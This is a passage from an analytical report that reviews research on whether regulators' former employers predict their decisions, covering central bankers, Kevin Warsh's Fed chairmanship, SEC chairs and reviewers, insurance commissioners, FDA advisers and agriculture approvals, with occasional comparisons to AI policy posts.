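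Ministers may also have less freedom to act on their own views, because they can quickly lose their jobs if they defy their party or cabinet. An AI adviser in the White House is in a similar position, so the result for ministers may be a better guide to such posts than the result for central bankers.

But the difference between the two offices could be due to chance. The estimates differ by 0.013, only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat them as independent, so the data are compatible with a modest effect for both offices or for neither.

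The null result also covers only deregulation. Wirsching cites work by Jochimsen and Thomasius on Germany's states, where finance ministers who had worked in the financial sector ran significantly lower budget deficits. The ministers' own party preferences did not seem to matter.

A minister who deregulated by one standard deviation more than another was about 6 percentage points more likely to join the leadership or board of a private financial company straight after leaving office. The average for all ministers was 12.5%. The link came almost entirely from ministers of left-wing parties. Wirsching's explanation is that deregulation is a more convincing signal from a politician whose own voters dislike it.

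### Former bankers and inflation

Officials from finance may prefer looser banking rules, but they seem to prefer stricter monetary policy. Economists call officials hawks if they put more weight on fighting inflation, and doves if they are more willing to accept it for the sake of growth and jobs. The studies Wirsching cites on former bankers' hawkishness include *The Educational and Professional Background of Central Bankers* (Göhlmann and Vaubel 2005), which appeared in a journal in 2007.

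According to Wirsching, Christopher Adolph's *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) found that central bankers were most hawkish if they had worked in finance before joining the committee that sets interest rates and returned to finance afterwards. Adolph calls the financial sector a "shadow principal" because it can influence officials through the prospect of future jobs, although it has no formal authority over them.

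Both findings are consistent with banks' interests. Banks lose when inflation erodes the value of their loans, and they dislike restrictions on their business.

Measuring hawkishness takes some care, because a central bank that raises rates during a burst of inflation may just be doing what any central bank would do. Researchers usually start from a Taylor rule, an equation that describes how a central bank responds to the economy:

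i* = r + β(π − π*) + γ(y − y*)

Here i* is the interest rate the bank aims for, r is the normal rate, π is inflation, π* is the inflation target, y is output and y* is its trend. A hawk responds strongly to inflation above the target (a large β), while a dove gives more weight to output (γ).

*The Central Bank Governor and Interest Rate Setting by Committee* (Van Ommeren and Piccillo, 2019) estimated rules of this kind for six countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The rule often changed when a new governor arrived, even though a committee of six to thirteen people votes on rates. In the data, American and Japanese governors never lost a vote. They may dominate their committees, or they may avoid proposing anything that would lose, but the change in the rule suggests that the governor matters.

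It is more doubtful whether a governor's former occupation matters. In *Party affiliation rather than former occupation*, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2015) found that in 20 OECD countries between 1974 and 2008, governors who belonged to a political party, whether of the left or the right, were more dovish than those who did not. Occupational background made very little difference once they accounted for party membership. Party members also responded less to inflation the longer they stayed in office.

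This counts against the claim that former bankers are hawks. They might look hawkish in other studies partly because fewer of them belong to parties. The studies use different samples and methods, so Neuenkirch and Neumeier's results do not settle the question. Still, a forecaster should check a governor's party membership before drawing conclusions from past work at a bank.

### What officials have lived through

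Officials also bring experiences to office that have nothing to do with their employers. For a BIS working paper, *The life experience of central bankers and monetary policy decisions*, Madeira (2025) collected biographical information on 5,023 governors, deputies and board members in more than 200 countries. For each person with enough data, Madeira calculated the inflation forecast they would make if they learned only from the inflation they had lived through since age 18, so members of the same committee get different forecasts if they were born in different decades.

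These personal forecasts helped predict central banks' interest rates, even after Madeira controlled for recent inflation and growth, lasting differences between countries, and conditions common to all of them at the time. The forecasts were also associated with more hawkish speeches. An official's biography can therefore add information to the economic data, although in this case the useful details are date of birth and country.

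The effect was weaker in advanced economies, where most of the important AI posts are. It was also weaker for central bankers who had been finance ministers or treasury secretaries, and for those who had studied or worked abroad. Perhaps wider experience gives people more to draw on than their own memories. Central bankers' personal forecasts of economic growth, unlike those of inflation, had little influence on interest rates.

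Madeira also found that central bankers who had lived through natural disasters expressed less concern about the climate in their speeches, and that their central banks were later to join an international network on greening the financial system. Most people would probably expect the opposite, which shows how risky it is to guess the direction of an effect from someone's life story.

### Kevin Warsh at the Federal Reserve

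In January 2026, President Trump chose Kevin Warsh to succeed Jerome Powell as chair of the Fed. Warsh had worked at the investment bank Morgan Stanley early in his career, then on the National Economic Council and as a Fed governor, according to Morningstar's *What Kevin Warsh as Fed Chair could mean for US interest rates*. Wirsching's coding counts all experience in finance, so it would include him.

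Forecasters had conflicting evidence about Warsh. His career in finance and his reputation as a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011 suggested he would be a hawk. But in 2025 he argued publicly for lower rates, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump Picks a Reinvented Warsh to Lead the Federal Reserve* (2026) described as going against his longstanding reputation. According to Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026), Trump said when Warsh took over in late May that he was confident Warsh would lower rates and would not have picked him otherwise.

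Around the time of Warsh's nomination, futures prices implied two quarter-point interest-rate cuts in 2026, from a range of 3.5% to 3.75%, GDN Online reported. Analysts at Deutsche Bank were more sceptical about Warsh's change of heart, and said in a note quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Kevin Warsh Won't Revolutionize the Federal Reserve* that they did not see him as "structurally dovish".

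The Fed left interest rates unchanged at Warsh's first meeting as chair. On 16 September it raised them by a quarter of a point, the first increase in three years. Warsh surprised investors with what CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) called a "decidedly hawkish message". On 28 October the Fed held the rate at 3.75% to 4%, and Warsh did not rule out another rise in December.

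So Warsh's older reputation was a better predictor than his recent statements or his appointer's stated wish, but this is limited evidence. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh says that inflation has been above the 2% target for close to six years, while growth is strong and unemployment is lower than a year ago. Almost any chair following a Taylor rule would raise rates in those conditions. To show that Warsh is a hawk, one would need evidence that the Fed raised rates by more than its past behaviour implied.

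New governors may also be stricter at first. Van Ommeren and Piccillo cite a study of 50 changes of central bank head in 15 OECD countries, which found that governors fought inflation more aggressively in their first four to eight quarters. The usual explanation is that they want to establish a reputation. Warsh had particular reason to do so, since Reuters reports that market doubts about his independence helped push him into a hard line.

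Others on the committee were more hawkish than Warsh. In October, two of its twelve voting members dissented because they wanted another rate increase immediately. They were Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Cook was an academic economist before she joined the Fed, while Hammack had spent decades at Goldman Sachs.

Warsh's case shows that an appointer's wishes can poorly predict what an official does when the official has real discretion. The same had happened with Powell, whom Trump also appointed and soon fell out with over interest rates. The president has no vote on the Fed committee that sets rates. Clayton's AI task force is not protected from the president in this way, so Trump's stated aims should predict its work better than they predicted Warsh's.

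## Finance: agency heads, commissioners and examiners

Central bank governors from private finance presided over faster deregulation, but research on American agency heads points in the opposite direction. In Duchin and Wang's data, agencies brought 53% more enforcement actions under heads who came from the private sector and later returned to it. These agencies also scored 17% higher on a measure of rulemaking that gives more weight to important rules, and 14% higher when the measure covered only rules that add regulation. If earlier jobs in industry produced these results, they made agency heads stricter with companies rather than more lenient.

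### Agency heads who came from industry and went back

The data cover roughly 500 heads of 50 agencies between 2000 and 2022. Some of the agencies, such as the SEC, police finance, while others regulate aviation, food or wildlife. The enforcement data come from the watchdog group Good Jobs First, whose Violation Tracker database contains 538,514 cases. Duchin and Wang attributed each case to whoever headed the agency on the date of the penalty. As Wirsching did with countries, they compared each agency with itself over time and removed changes common to all agencies in a given year. They also controlled for each head's age, sex and party.

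The median agency takes seven actions a year, so a 53% increase would mean only about four more.

The 486% increase in the value of penalties is less reliable. In at least a quarter of the yearly records, the agency imposed no penalty big enough for the database, which leaves out anything under $5,000. Zero has no logarithm, so Duchin and Wang added one dollar to every total before taking logs. A year without recorded penalties then scores 0, and the median year, with $2.3 million, scores 14.6. The 486% increase corresponds to an estimated effect of 1.77 on this scale. An agency head could produce all of it by imposing $2.3 million instead of nothing in 12% of years (1.77 / 14.6 = 0.12) and changing nothing in the others. The increase may therefore reflect how often agencies imposed penalties more than how large those penalties were.

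The evidence on rulemaking is weaker still, since the estimates are significant only at the 10% level. Duchin and Wang stress that the extra rules added regulation rather than removing it. But their estimates are 0.133 (standard error 0.070) for rules that add regulation and 0.091 (standard error 0.092) for rules that remove it, which are too close to support much of a contrast.

The definition of these heads is a bigger problem for a forecaster. Duchin and Wang count only heads who spent more than six consecutive months in the private sector before the post and again after it, and nobody can know about the later job on the day of appointment. Only 48% of heads meet this definition, though 69% had worked in the private sector beforehand. So roughly three in ten of the heads who came from the private sector are in the comparison group, along with people who had never worked there. *Navigating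 the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) still uses this definition in its summary of the research.

If the heads who came from the private sector and did not return to it enforced no more than the rest of the comparison group, the gap between all heads with private-sector experience and all heads without it would be about 34%, not 53%. That smaller gap is an estimate of how much of the result a forecaster could use.

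It could be much smaller if heads enforce hard because they want a good job afterwards. A previous private-sector job would then matter only as a weak sign of a later one. The averages imply that about 70% of heads with private-sector experience took a private-sector job after leaving, compared with about 52% of those without.

Duchin and Wang favour explanations based on later jobs. They suggest that agency heads signal competence and also build "bureaucratic capital" by making regulation more active and complicated, so that firms will pay for someone who understands it. In support, they find that stricter enforcers went on to work for firms with higher sales per employee. But here too the record may have led to the job. An official with the same earlier career but a lenient record might not have been offered the job, and would then have counted in the other group.

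### Four SEC chairs with Wall Street ties

These results provide little evidence about the SEC, because 97% of its heads in the data fit the definition, leaving almost nobody to compare them with. Its last four confirmed chairs all had Wall Street ties. Mary Jo White and Jay Clayton had been lawyers for large financial institutions, and Gary Gensler had been a partner at Goldman Sachs. Paul Atkins had been a corporate lawyer, then an SEC commissioner, and then the head of a consulting firm that advised financial companies.

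Huffman and Jindra (2025), economists at the consultancy Brattle Group, counted the enforcement releases that the SEC published under each chair in *Evidence of SEC Enforcement Activity Around SEC Leadership Changes*. They found an average of 73.2 a month from April 2013 to January 2025, compared with 25.7 under Atkins. The table shows their figures alongside the SEC's own yearly totals of enforcement actions, averaged over each chair's full fiscal years (October to September).

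| Chair | Appointed by | Releases a month | Actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Jo White | Obama | 76.3 | (series starts in 2018) |
| Jay Clayton | Trump | 74.9 | 799 (2018–20) |
| Gary Gensler | Biden | 71.7 | 709 (2022–24) |
| Paul Atkins | Trump | 25.7 | 348 (2026) |

The 25.7 figure covers only Atkins's first 70 days in office. It leaves out September, when the SEC hurries to finish cases before its fiscal year ends and has published as many as 235 releases. The median month is a fairer comparison because a few busy Septembers hardly affect it. The median was 65 releases under White, 60 under Clayton, 55 under Gensler and 24 under Atkins. Releases are an imperfect count of cases, though, because one lawsuit can produce several.

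The SEC's own figures show that enforcement fell by about half, not by the two-thirds that the early count of releases suggested. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for fiscal 2026, Atkins's first full year. *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (Huffman and Jindra, 2026) gives yearly totals for 2018 to 2025 that average 710.

Part of the fall may be unrelated to Atkins's views. Huffman and Jindra point to low staffing and a government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025. They found only 92 actions in the first half of fiscal 2026. If the SEC counts the same way, about 256 came in the second half, well above the 144 in the same months of 2025.

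The slowdown also started before Atkins took office on 21 April 2025. Releases fell below their usual level that February, when Mark Uyeda was acting chair. According to NYU Stern, the SEC brought 52 cases against public companies in fiscal 2025 while Gensler was chair and four after he left. Some of that difference comes from what the SEC (2026), in its results for that year, called an "unprecedented rush" to bring cases before the inauguration. Even so, the timing fits a change of president better than a change of chair.

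Atkins's SEC disputes that fewer cases means weaker enforcement. It says its predecessors inflated their totals with cases that identified no direct harm to investors, and lists 95 over firms' failure to keep employees' messages, seven over the registration of crypto firms and six over the definition of a dealer. Those 108 cases span a little over three years, or about 30 a year. The yearly total fell by about 360 between Gensler's average and 2026, so dropping cases of these three kinds would explain less than a tenth of the fall.

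Companies seem to have gained the most. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* that actions against public companies fell by 71% in fiscal 2026. In the first half of that year, a record 54% of all actions targeted only individuals, but this was only about 50 cases because there were so few actions overall.

All four chairs had Wall Street ties, so the ties cannot explain why enforcement held roughly steady under three of them and halved under the fourth. The ties might still have made all four softer or harder than a chair who had been a career state prosecutor, but the SEC has had too few chairs with that background to check.

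The president's party would have helped predict SEC enforcement under Atkins but not under Clayton. Clayton's SEC brought more actions a year than Gensler's, although Clayton had the more business-friendly reputation. It also brought more stand-alone cases, which exclude routine follow-ups to earlier judgments. Covington's *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (2026) compares the first half of each chair's first full fiscal year and gives 145 for Clayton, 120 for Gensler and 67 for Atkins.

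Clayton and Atkins are the most useful comparison because both were corporate lawyers appointed by Trump. Trump may have wanted different things in his second term, but Atkins's record as a commissioner from 2002 to 2008 was also a better guide to his views than his private employers were. He had criticised large fines on companies, arguing that shareholders end up paying them. When such a record exists, what someone did or argued in a similar post is probably better evidence than where they worked before it.

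### Reviewers and their old audit firms

Staff decisions allow a cleaner test than chairs' records because there are thousands of these decisions and presidents do not pick the staff. Accountants in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance review companies' financial statements for errors. Most used to work for Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, the "Big Four" firms that audit most public companies. A reviewer may therefore check accounts that a former employer approved.

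Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, used freedom of information requests to learn the backgrounds of more than 250 of these accountants and studied over 19,000 reviews. The connection they measure varies by review, since a former Deloitte accountant is connected to the companies that Deloitte audits but not to those that KPMG audits. This makes it hard to attribute the results to the kind of person who leaves an audit firm for the government.

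Kubic and colleagues looked at statements that companies later had to correct and found that review teams with a connected member were about 30% less likely to have caught the error. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, which describes the version published in an accounting journal, gives detection rates of 16% to 19% for connected teams, depending on their size, and 32% for the others. By those rates, connected teams were 40% to 50% less likely to catch an error. The 30% figure may come from an earlier version of the analysis, or it may be adjusted for differences between the companies.

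Reviewers who had worked for a company's auditor asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong. When they did ask about those parts, they were less likely to get the company to correct its accounts. Toynbee suspects that none of this is deliberate. In *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, she stresses that these reviewers had no financial stake in the company or its auditor. They were reviewing only their old employer's clients.

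The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC, and weaker for people who had held another job between the audit firm and the agency. Socialisation and personal connections could both fade in this way. Either way, the finding supports counting ties to particular firms for only a limited time when coding a career.

The SEC seems to know about the problem, but it keeps these reviewers away from their old firm's clients only briefly. Their chance of being assigned to a company that their former employer had audited was 3% in their first year and 25% in their second, when the effect was still near its strongest.

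### Regional directors who understand finance

Officials who have worked in finance can be better at spotting misconduct, even though their ties to the industry can also lead them to overlook it. Harry Markopolos gave the SEC detailed evidence of Bernie Madoff's fraud, and the agency took almost a decade to open a formal investigation. Markopolos blamed its staff, whom he called "merely lawyers without any financial industry experience".

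Blann (2023) tested the idea behind that complaint in *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?* Regional directors run the offices that conduct most of the SEC's investigations, and fewer than 20% of those in the sample had worked in finance or accounting before joining the agency. A company typically had a 4.2% chance of coming under investigation. After controlling for the region, the director and the company, the chance was 1.2 percentage points (about 29%) higher under a director with financial experience.

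Blann's results suggest that directors with financial experience opened more investigations because of their expertise. They opened more into fraud and disclosure, where it helps to be able to read accounts, but Blann did not find an increase in technical legal matters. The difference was also larger for companies with complicated finances, and these directors finished investigations faster. If they had simply been more aggressive, we would expect more investigations of every kind.

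So few directors had financial experience that a few energetic ones could strongly influence the result. The SEC may also have sent these directors to offices where it expected more fraud, although the controls for region should account for some of that.

Blann's coding covers work in finance or accounting, which differs from the usual idea of a Wall Street background. It would include Gensler but leave out White and Clayton, who were lawyers. A lawyer who has spent years defending banks may know their executives well but be unable to spot a false valuation.

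### Insurance commissioners before and after office

American states regulate insurance, and each has a commissioner with a good deal of discretion. Commissioners must normally have every insurer examined at least once every five years to check that it can pay its claims. They can order an examination earlier, and they decide what happens after it. For each insurer, one state does most of the monitoring, so a lenient commissioner can affect customers across the country.

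*The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) traces the careers of 271 insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 37% worked in insurance after leaving office. These commissioners carried out around 9% fewer examinations a year than the others and were about 14% less likely to examine an insurer early. When they did examine an insurer, they were also 7% less likely to make it correct its financial statements.

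All of these results concern commissioners' later jobs, and previous work in insurance is only a control variable. Commissioners who came from insurance and those who later joined it overlap less than one might expect. Of all commissioners, 34% came from the industry and 16% both came from it and went back. So about 47% of those who came from insurance returned to it, while about 32% of the rest moved into it for the first time.

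These shares show that the finding is of little help in predicting leniency on the day a commissioner is appointed. Suppose that all the leniency belongs to commissioners who will later work in insurance, and that previous jobs have no effect of their own. A commissioner from the industry is 15 percentage points more likely to be one of them, so we would expect 15% of the 9% difference, or a little over 1% fewer examinations a year, which is too small to notice.

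A forecaster might learn more from state laws that limit which jobs former officials can take than from the jobs themselves, because the laws are visible in advance. Tenekedjieva studied 14 changes to such laws in 12 states. After the laws became stricter, commissioners who would later work in insurance became less lenient. This suggests that the prospect of a job affected what they did in office, and that they were not just lenient people who liked the industry.

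Grace and Phillips (2008), in *Regulator performance, regulatory environment and outcomes*, found some evidence that commissioners who described themselves as consumer advocates lowered car insurance prices in states that regulated those prices. These self-descriptions are usually available early, but they reflect what officials say they want to do, not where they have worked. Like Atkins's old speeches, they may be a more direct guide to policy than officials' past employers.

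### Officials who leave for industry

Research on other financial officials who leave for industry often finds that they were strict. According to Duchin and Wang's review, deHaan and colleagues (2015) found more aggressive enforcement by SEC lawyers who later moved to the private sector, and Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. The second finding may only mean that banks hire more experts when they face more enforcement. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022) found that SEC lawyers filed more enforcement actions once they faced tighter limits on their next job, which is evidence against the idea that the hope of a job makes officials stricter.

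### One firm or a whole industry

An article summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door covers several distinct practices, and the SEC studies support this. Prior work in finance was associated with more investigations, while prior work for a company's auditor was associated with missed errors. The same person could show both patterns. For example, a former Deloitte accountant might be better than a career lawyer at finding fraud in general, but worse than a former KPMG accountant at finding it among Deloitte's clients.

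Ties to a particular firm seem to predict officials' decisions more clearly than ties to a sector. About 76% of the SEC's reviewers had worked for one of the Big Four, so coding them as "former auditors" would put most of them in one group. Knowing which firm each reviewer came from identifies the reviews in which they were likely to miss an error. With sector ties, even the direction is uncertain, because central bank governors from finance presided over more deregulation, while regional directors from finance opened more investigations. The comparison is loose because these studies measure different decisions by officials with very different powers.

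The clearer prediction is about how an official will treat one firm or its clients, which may be a small part of an agency's work. If a former employee of one AI developer directed the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, a forecaster might reasonably worry about the tests of that developer's models but would have much less reason to expect fewer tests overall. Ethics rules may also keep an agency's top officials out of the decisions their ties would affect, as they did with White.

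Investors seem to think that particular ties matter. In November 2008, news broke that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. In *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) found that shares in financial firms with connections to Geithner rose about 6% more than expected after the first full day of trading, and about 12% more after ten trading days. The shares fell back when his tax problems threatened the nomination.

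These prices reflect investors' expectations, not Geithner's later actions. Investors may have thought Geithner would favour people he knew, or only that he would turn to them for advice in a crisis that left the Treasury with unusual discretion. They may also have been wrong. The connections included meetings with the firms' executives while Geithner was at the New York Fed. He had never worked for a bank, so a forecaster who coded only former employers would have missed these connections.

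## Medicines: drug regulators and their advisers

Drug regulation makes it easier to distinguish the effects of ties to a firm from those of ties to an industry. Outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on one company's product at a time, and they must disclose financial ties to that company or its competitors. Researchers can therefore compare how people with different ties voted on the same drug. The effect of FDA leaders' ties is harder to judge, because the law and the agency's career staff determine much of what happens to a drug.

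### What an FDA leader can change

Since 1962, US law has required companies to show "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. Career scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) check the data, and a senior career official usually signs the decision. The FDA commissioner, a political appointee, normally stays out of individual approvals. The directors of the agency's center for drugs and its center for biologics (vaccines, blood products and gene therapies) are more involved in these decisions and can overrule their reviewers.

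The FDA can also consult its more than 30 advisory committees, which cover many scientific topics, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Their votes are not binding, but the agency usually follows them. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports that the FDA declined to approve 67% of drugs after a negative vote, so it approved about a third. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when the agency and its advisers disagreed between 2010 and 2021, the agency was more likely to favour approval.

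These limits leave a leader considerable discretion. What counts as "substantial" evidence is a matter of judgment, and for serious diseases the FDA can accept an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on that basis, over its advisory committee's objections. At the conference AJMC covered, former FDA official Sean Tunis said the agency knew the evidence was limited but thought the unmet need justified approval. A more cautious leader could have refused the drug under the same statute.

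Leaders can also change procedures. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to an advisory committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to FAS's *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reports that Robert Califf, twice FDA commissioner, disliked what he called the "gladiator vote" on individual products and preferred committees to discuss general questions. In October 2026 the FDA announced a new framework for reviewing rare disease drugs. An analyst quoted in Jensen (2026), *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, thought it might leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

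Heidi Overton, President Trump's nominee for FDA commissioner, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that she would "follow the law" on key decisions (Gardner, 2026, *FDA nominee Overton parries vaccine questions at Senate hearing*). The law leaves many of those decisions to the FDA's judgment, so her answer was little help in predicting them.

### How advisers with company ties vote

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied all 221 meetings that the drug center's committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting adviser disclosed a financial tie, most often consulting work or an investment. Members had to sit out a meeting only about 1% of the time.

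Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a product, and 34 of those votes were unanimous. In the rest, Lurie and colleagues compared advisers with and without ties at the same meeting. Those with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.28). For ties to the drug's own maker the ratio was 0.74, but this estimate came from 11 meetings and had an interval of 0.39 to 1.39, so the result is compatible with a sizeable bias in either direction.

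The researchers checked these results with a simulation. For each meeting, they set the chance that an adviser with a tie would vote yes to the share of advisers without ties who did. They then drew votes at random using those chances and counted the yes votes, repeating this 100,000 times. Advisers with ties to competitors actually cast 36 yes votes. If the ties made no difference, they should have cast about 29.5, and almost certainly no more than 34.5.

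Leaving out every adviser with a tie would not have reversed any result. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 of 43 meetings, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because many of the votes were unanimously in favour and leaving out anyone from those votes would have shrunk the margin.

Ties may have mattered more at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, a meeting the study did not cover. Lurie and colleagues cite reports that advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, while the other advisers cast 56% of theirs for them. Without the paid consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

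*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) uses far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It distinguishes advisers whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from those who also had ties to its competitors. The table converts the study's odds ratios into probabilities, which are easier to picture, for a drug on which an adviser without ties has an even chance of voting yes.

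| Adviser's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 60% |
| Sponsor's advisory board, and no competitor's | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 83% |

The estimate in the bottom row is large but imprecise. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 15 for the odds ratio, or 62% to 94% for the chance of a yes vote. Even an effect at the low end would be enough to swing a close vote.

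### Why a tie to one company may matter more

An adviser who consults for both a sponsor and its main competitor has something to gain and something to lose from either vote, unlike an adviser paid only by the sponsor. Experts whom several companies want to hire may also depend less on any one of them.

Companies also presumably invite people onto their advisory boards who already think well of their drugs, and some of these people may have helped plan the drugs' trials. An adviser's tie to a company would then predict their vote without having caused it.

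Any of these explanations would count against the idea that contact with industry makes people generally sympathetic to it. If contact had that effect, advisers with ties to several companies should be at least as favourable as those with ties to one. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) found that advisers who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to back the sponsor than advisers with no ties.

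Lurie and colleagues found the opposite pattern and suggested that a tie to any drug company might be a sign of a favourable attitude to industry. Pham-Kanter's larger sample deserves more weight, but the gap between the odds ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be chance. Calculated from the p-values, it is only about 0.9 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The advisory board result is better evidence for treating ties to one company differently, as is the similar pattern among the SEC's reviewers, who missed more errors when a former employer had audited the accounts.

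Most of the advisers' ties were also more recent than those of a typical political appointee. The FDA's disclosure form asked about consulting and speaking in the previous 12 months, and about investments that advisers still held. Someone who left a company five years ago and sold their shares may well be less biased than these advisers.

### Ties often come with expertise

Companies often want to hire the people who know most about a disease, and that expertise alone may lead them to vote differently. Kyle and Camara found in *Experts and Financial Ties* that advisers with industry ties published more and won more public research grants. They estimated each adviser's skill separately from any bias. Advisers with ties voted yes more often and were more skilled, but removing the ties would have changed the chance of a yes vote only slightly.

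Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the relationship between advisers' ties and their votes depends on how a tie is defined. Under the FDA's narrow definition, advisers with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader definition they were significantly less likely to. They also found that after Congress passed a law that in effect excluded advisers with conflicts, expertise on the committees dropped sharply and votes for approval rose. This gives some reason to doubt that banning industry veterans would make an AI agency stricter.

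Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found no consistent link between advisers' ties and their votes. The link was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties had 3 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Selection probably explains a good part of this, since companies can choose whose travel to pay for. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker in.

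### How many health appointees come from industry

Genevieve Kanter, who published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter, and Daniel Carpenter later studied the careers of 766 political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. USC Schaeffer Center's *Study of “Revolving Door” in Washington Shows One-Third of HHS Appointees Leave* summarises their 2023 paper, which covers appointments from 2004 to 2020. About 15% of the appointees came straight from private industry and 32% left for it.

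At least 17% of all appointees went into industry without having come directly from it, and they made up more than half of those who left for industry jobs. An appointee's employer before the appointment is therefore a poor predictor of their employer after it. The 15% figure counts only appointees who came directly from industry, so it understates how many had ever worked there.

These counts do not show whether an appointee from a drug company was lenient, strict or too junior to matter. Kanter said that she was most concerned about whether the movement of staff biases decisions, and planned to study that next. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs and found that 15 of the 26 who left later worked or consulted for the industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. That finding is also limited,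 because it covers only reviewers' work after leaving the agency.

### Crop approvals at the Department of Agriculture

Companies need permission from the US Department of Agriculture to field-test genetically engineered crops. In *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, Katic (2015) examined whether companies got permission faster when they had ties to the department's leaders. The study covers 4,603 applications from 20 companies between 1998 and 2006. The department eventually approved about 96% of them, so Katic measured how long approval took, which ranged from the same day to 452 days.

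Katic modelled waiting times, controlling for crop type, the department's workload, the president's party and differences between companies. Companies whose previous approvals had been slow were more likely to have ties to the department, so a simple comparison could have hidden a benefit from those ties. Katic therefore estimated each company's chance of having a tie and adjusted for it.

A company's approvals came about 2.5 days faster while one of its former employees held a senior post at the department, and about seven days faster while the department employed someone who would later join the company. The company no longer had an advantage once that person had moved.

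The result for incoming ties is fragile. Of the 252 senior officials whose careers Katic traced, only three had come from these companies. One was Ann Veneman, the secretary of agriculture from 2001, who had been at Calgene, a biotechnology company that Monsanto bought. As head of the department, she is unlikely to have dealt with individual field trials. Monsanto submitted 78% of the applications, so the estimate may largely be a comparison of Monsanto's approvals in the Veneman years with those at other times. Anything else that sped up the process in those years could look like an effect of her background.

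*Caught in the Revolving Door* (Katic 2024), the version published in a journal, covers only officials who left to become lobbyists. It finds faster approvals just before an official moved to a company's own lobbying staff, and no benefit afterwards. Even if the earlier result for incoming ties is right, getting a permit 2.5 days sooner is hardly a change in the direction of policy when almost every applicant gets one.

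### Four FDA leaders

The cases below compare what an observer could have predicted from each leader's past employers with what the leader had said or written before taking office. Because the cases are hand-picked, they can illustrate how a forecast succeeds or fails but cannot prove which kind of evidence predicts better.

| Leader | Past affiliations suggested | Published views suggested | Record in office |
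|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Gottlieb, commissioner 2017–19 | Looser policy (venture capital, consulting for drug companies) | Faster approvals and more competition from generic drugs | Many approvals, then a campaign against teenage vaping |
| Robert Califf, commissioner 2016–17 and 2022–25 | Looser policy (company-funded trials, consulting) | Larger and better trials | Let a disputed approval stand, later withdrew a drug that had failed a trial |
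| George Tidmarsh, head of the drug center 2025 | Looser policy (founded and ran drug companies) | Less clear than for the others | Publicly questioned an approved drug, left within four months |
| Vinay Prasad, head of the biologics center 2025–26 | Unclear (university doctor) | Stricter approvals | Stricter on COVID-19 vaccines and some gene therapies, more flexible on custom-made ones |

Gottlieb's record on drugs is consistent with both his past employment and his views. The drug center approved 46 new drugs in 2017 and 59 in 2018, the most in any year up to then. But approvals depend heavily on what companies submit. Califf's background can't explain why the center approved 22 new drugs in 2016, when he was commissioner for most of the year, and 55 in 2023, when he was commissioner again. Any study of commissioners' backgrounds and approval rates would have to allow for the applications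 each commissioner inherited, and would have few commissioners to compare.

Vaping is a better test of Gottlieb's industry ties, because he had been on the board of Kure, a chain of vape shops. In 2017 he gave e-cigarette makers several more years to apply for authorisation, as those ties might have suggested. The next year, after surveys showed a steep rise in teenage vaping, he called it an epidemic and moved to restrict sales of flavoured products. Whether his ties seem to predict his policy therefore depends on whether it is judged after one year or two.

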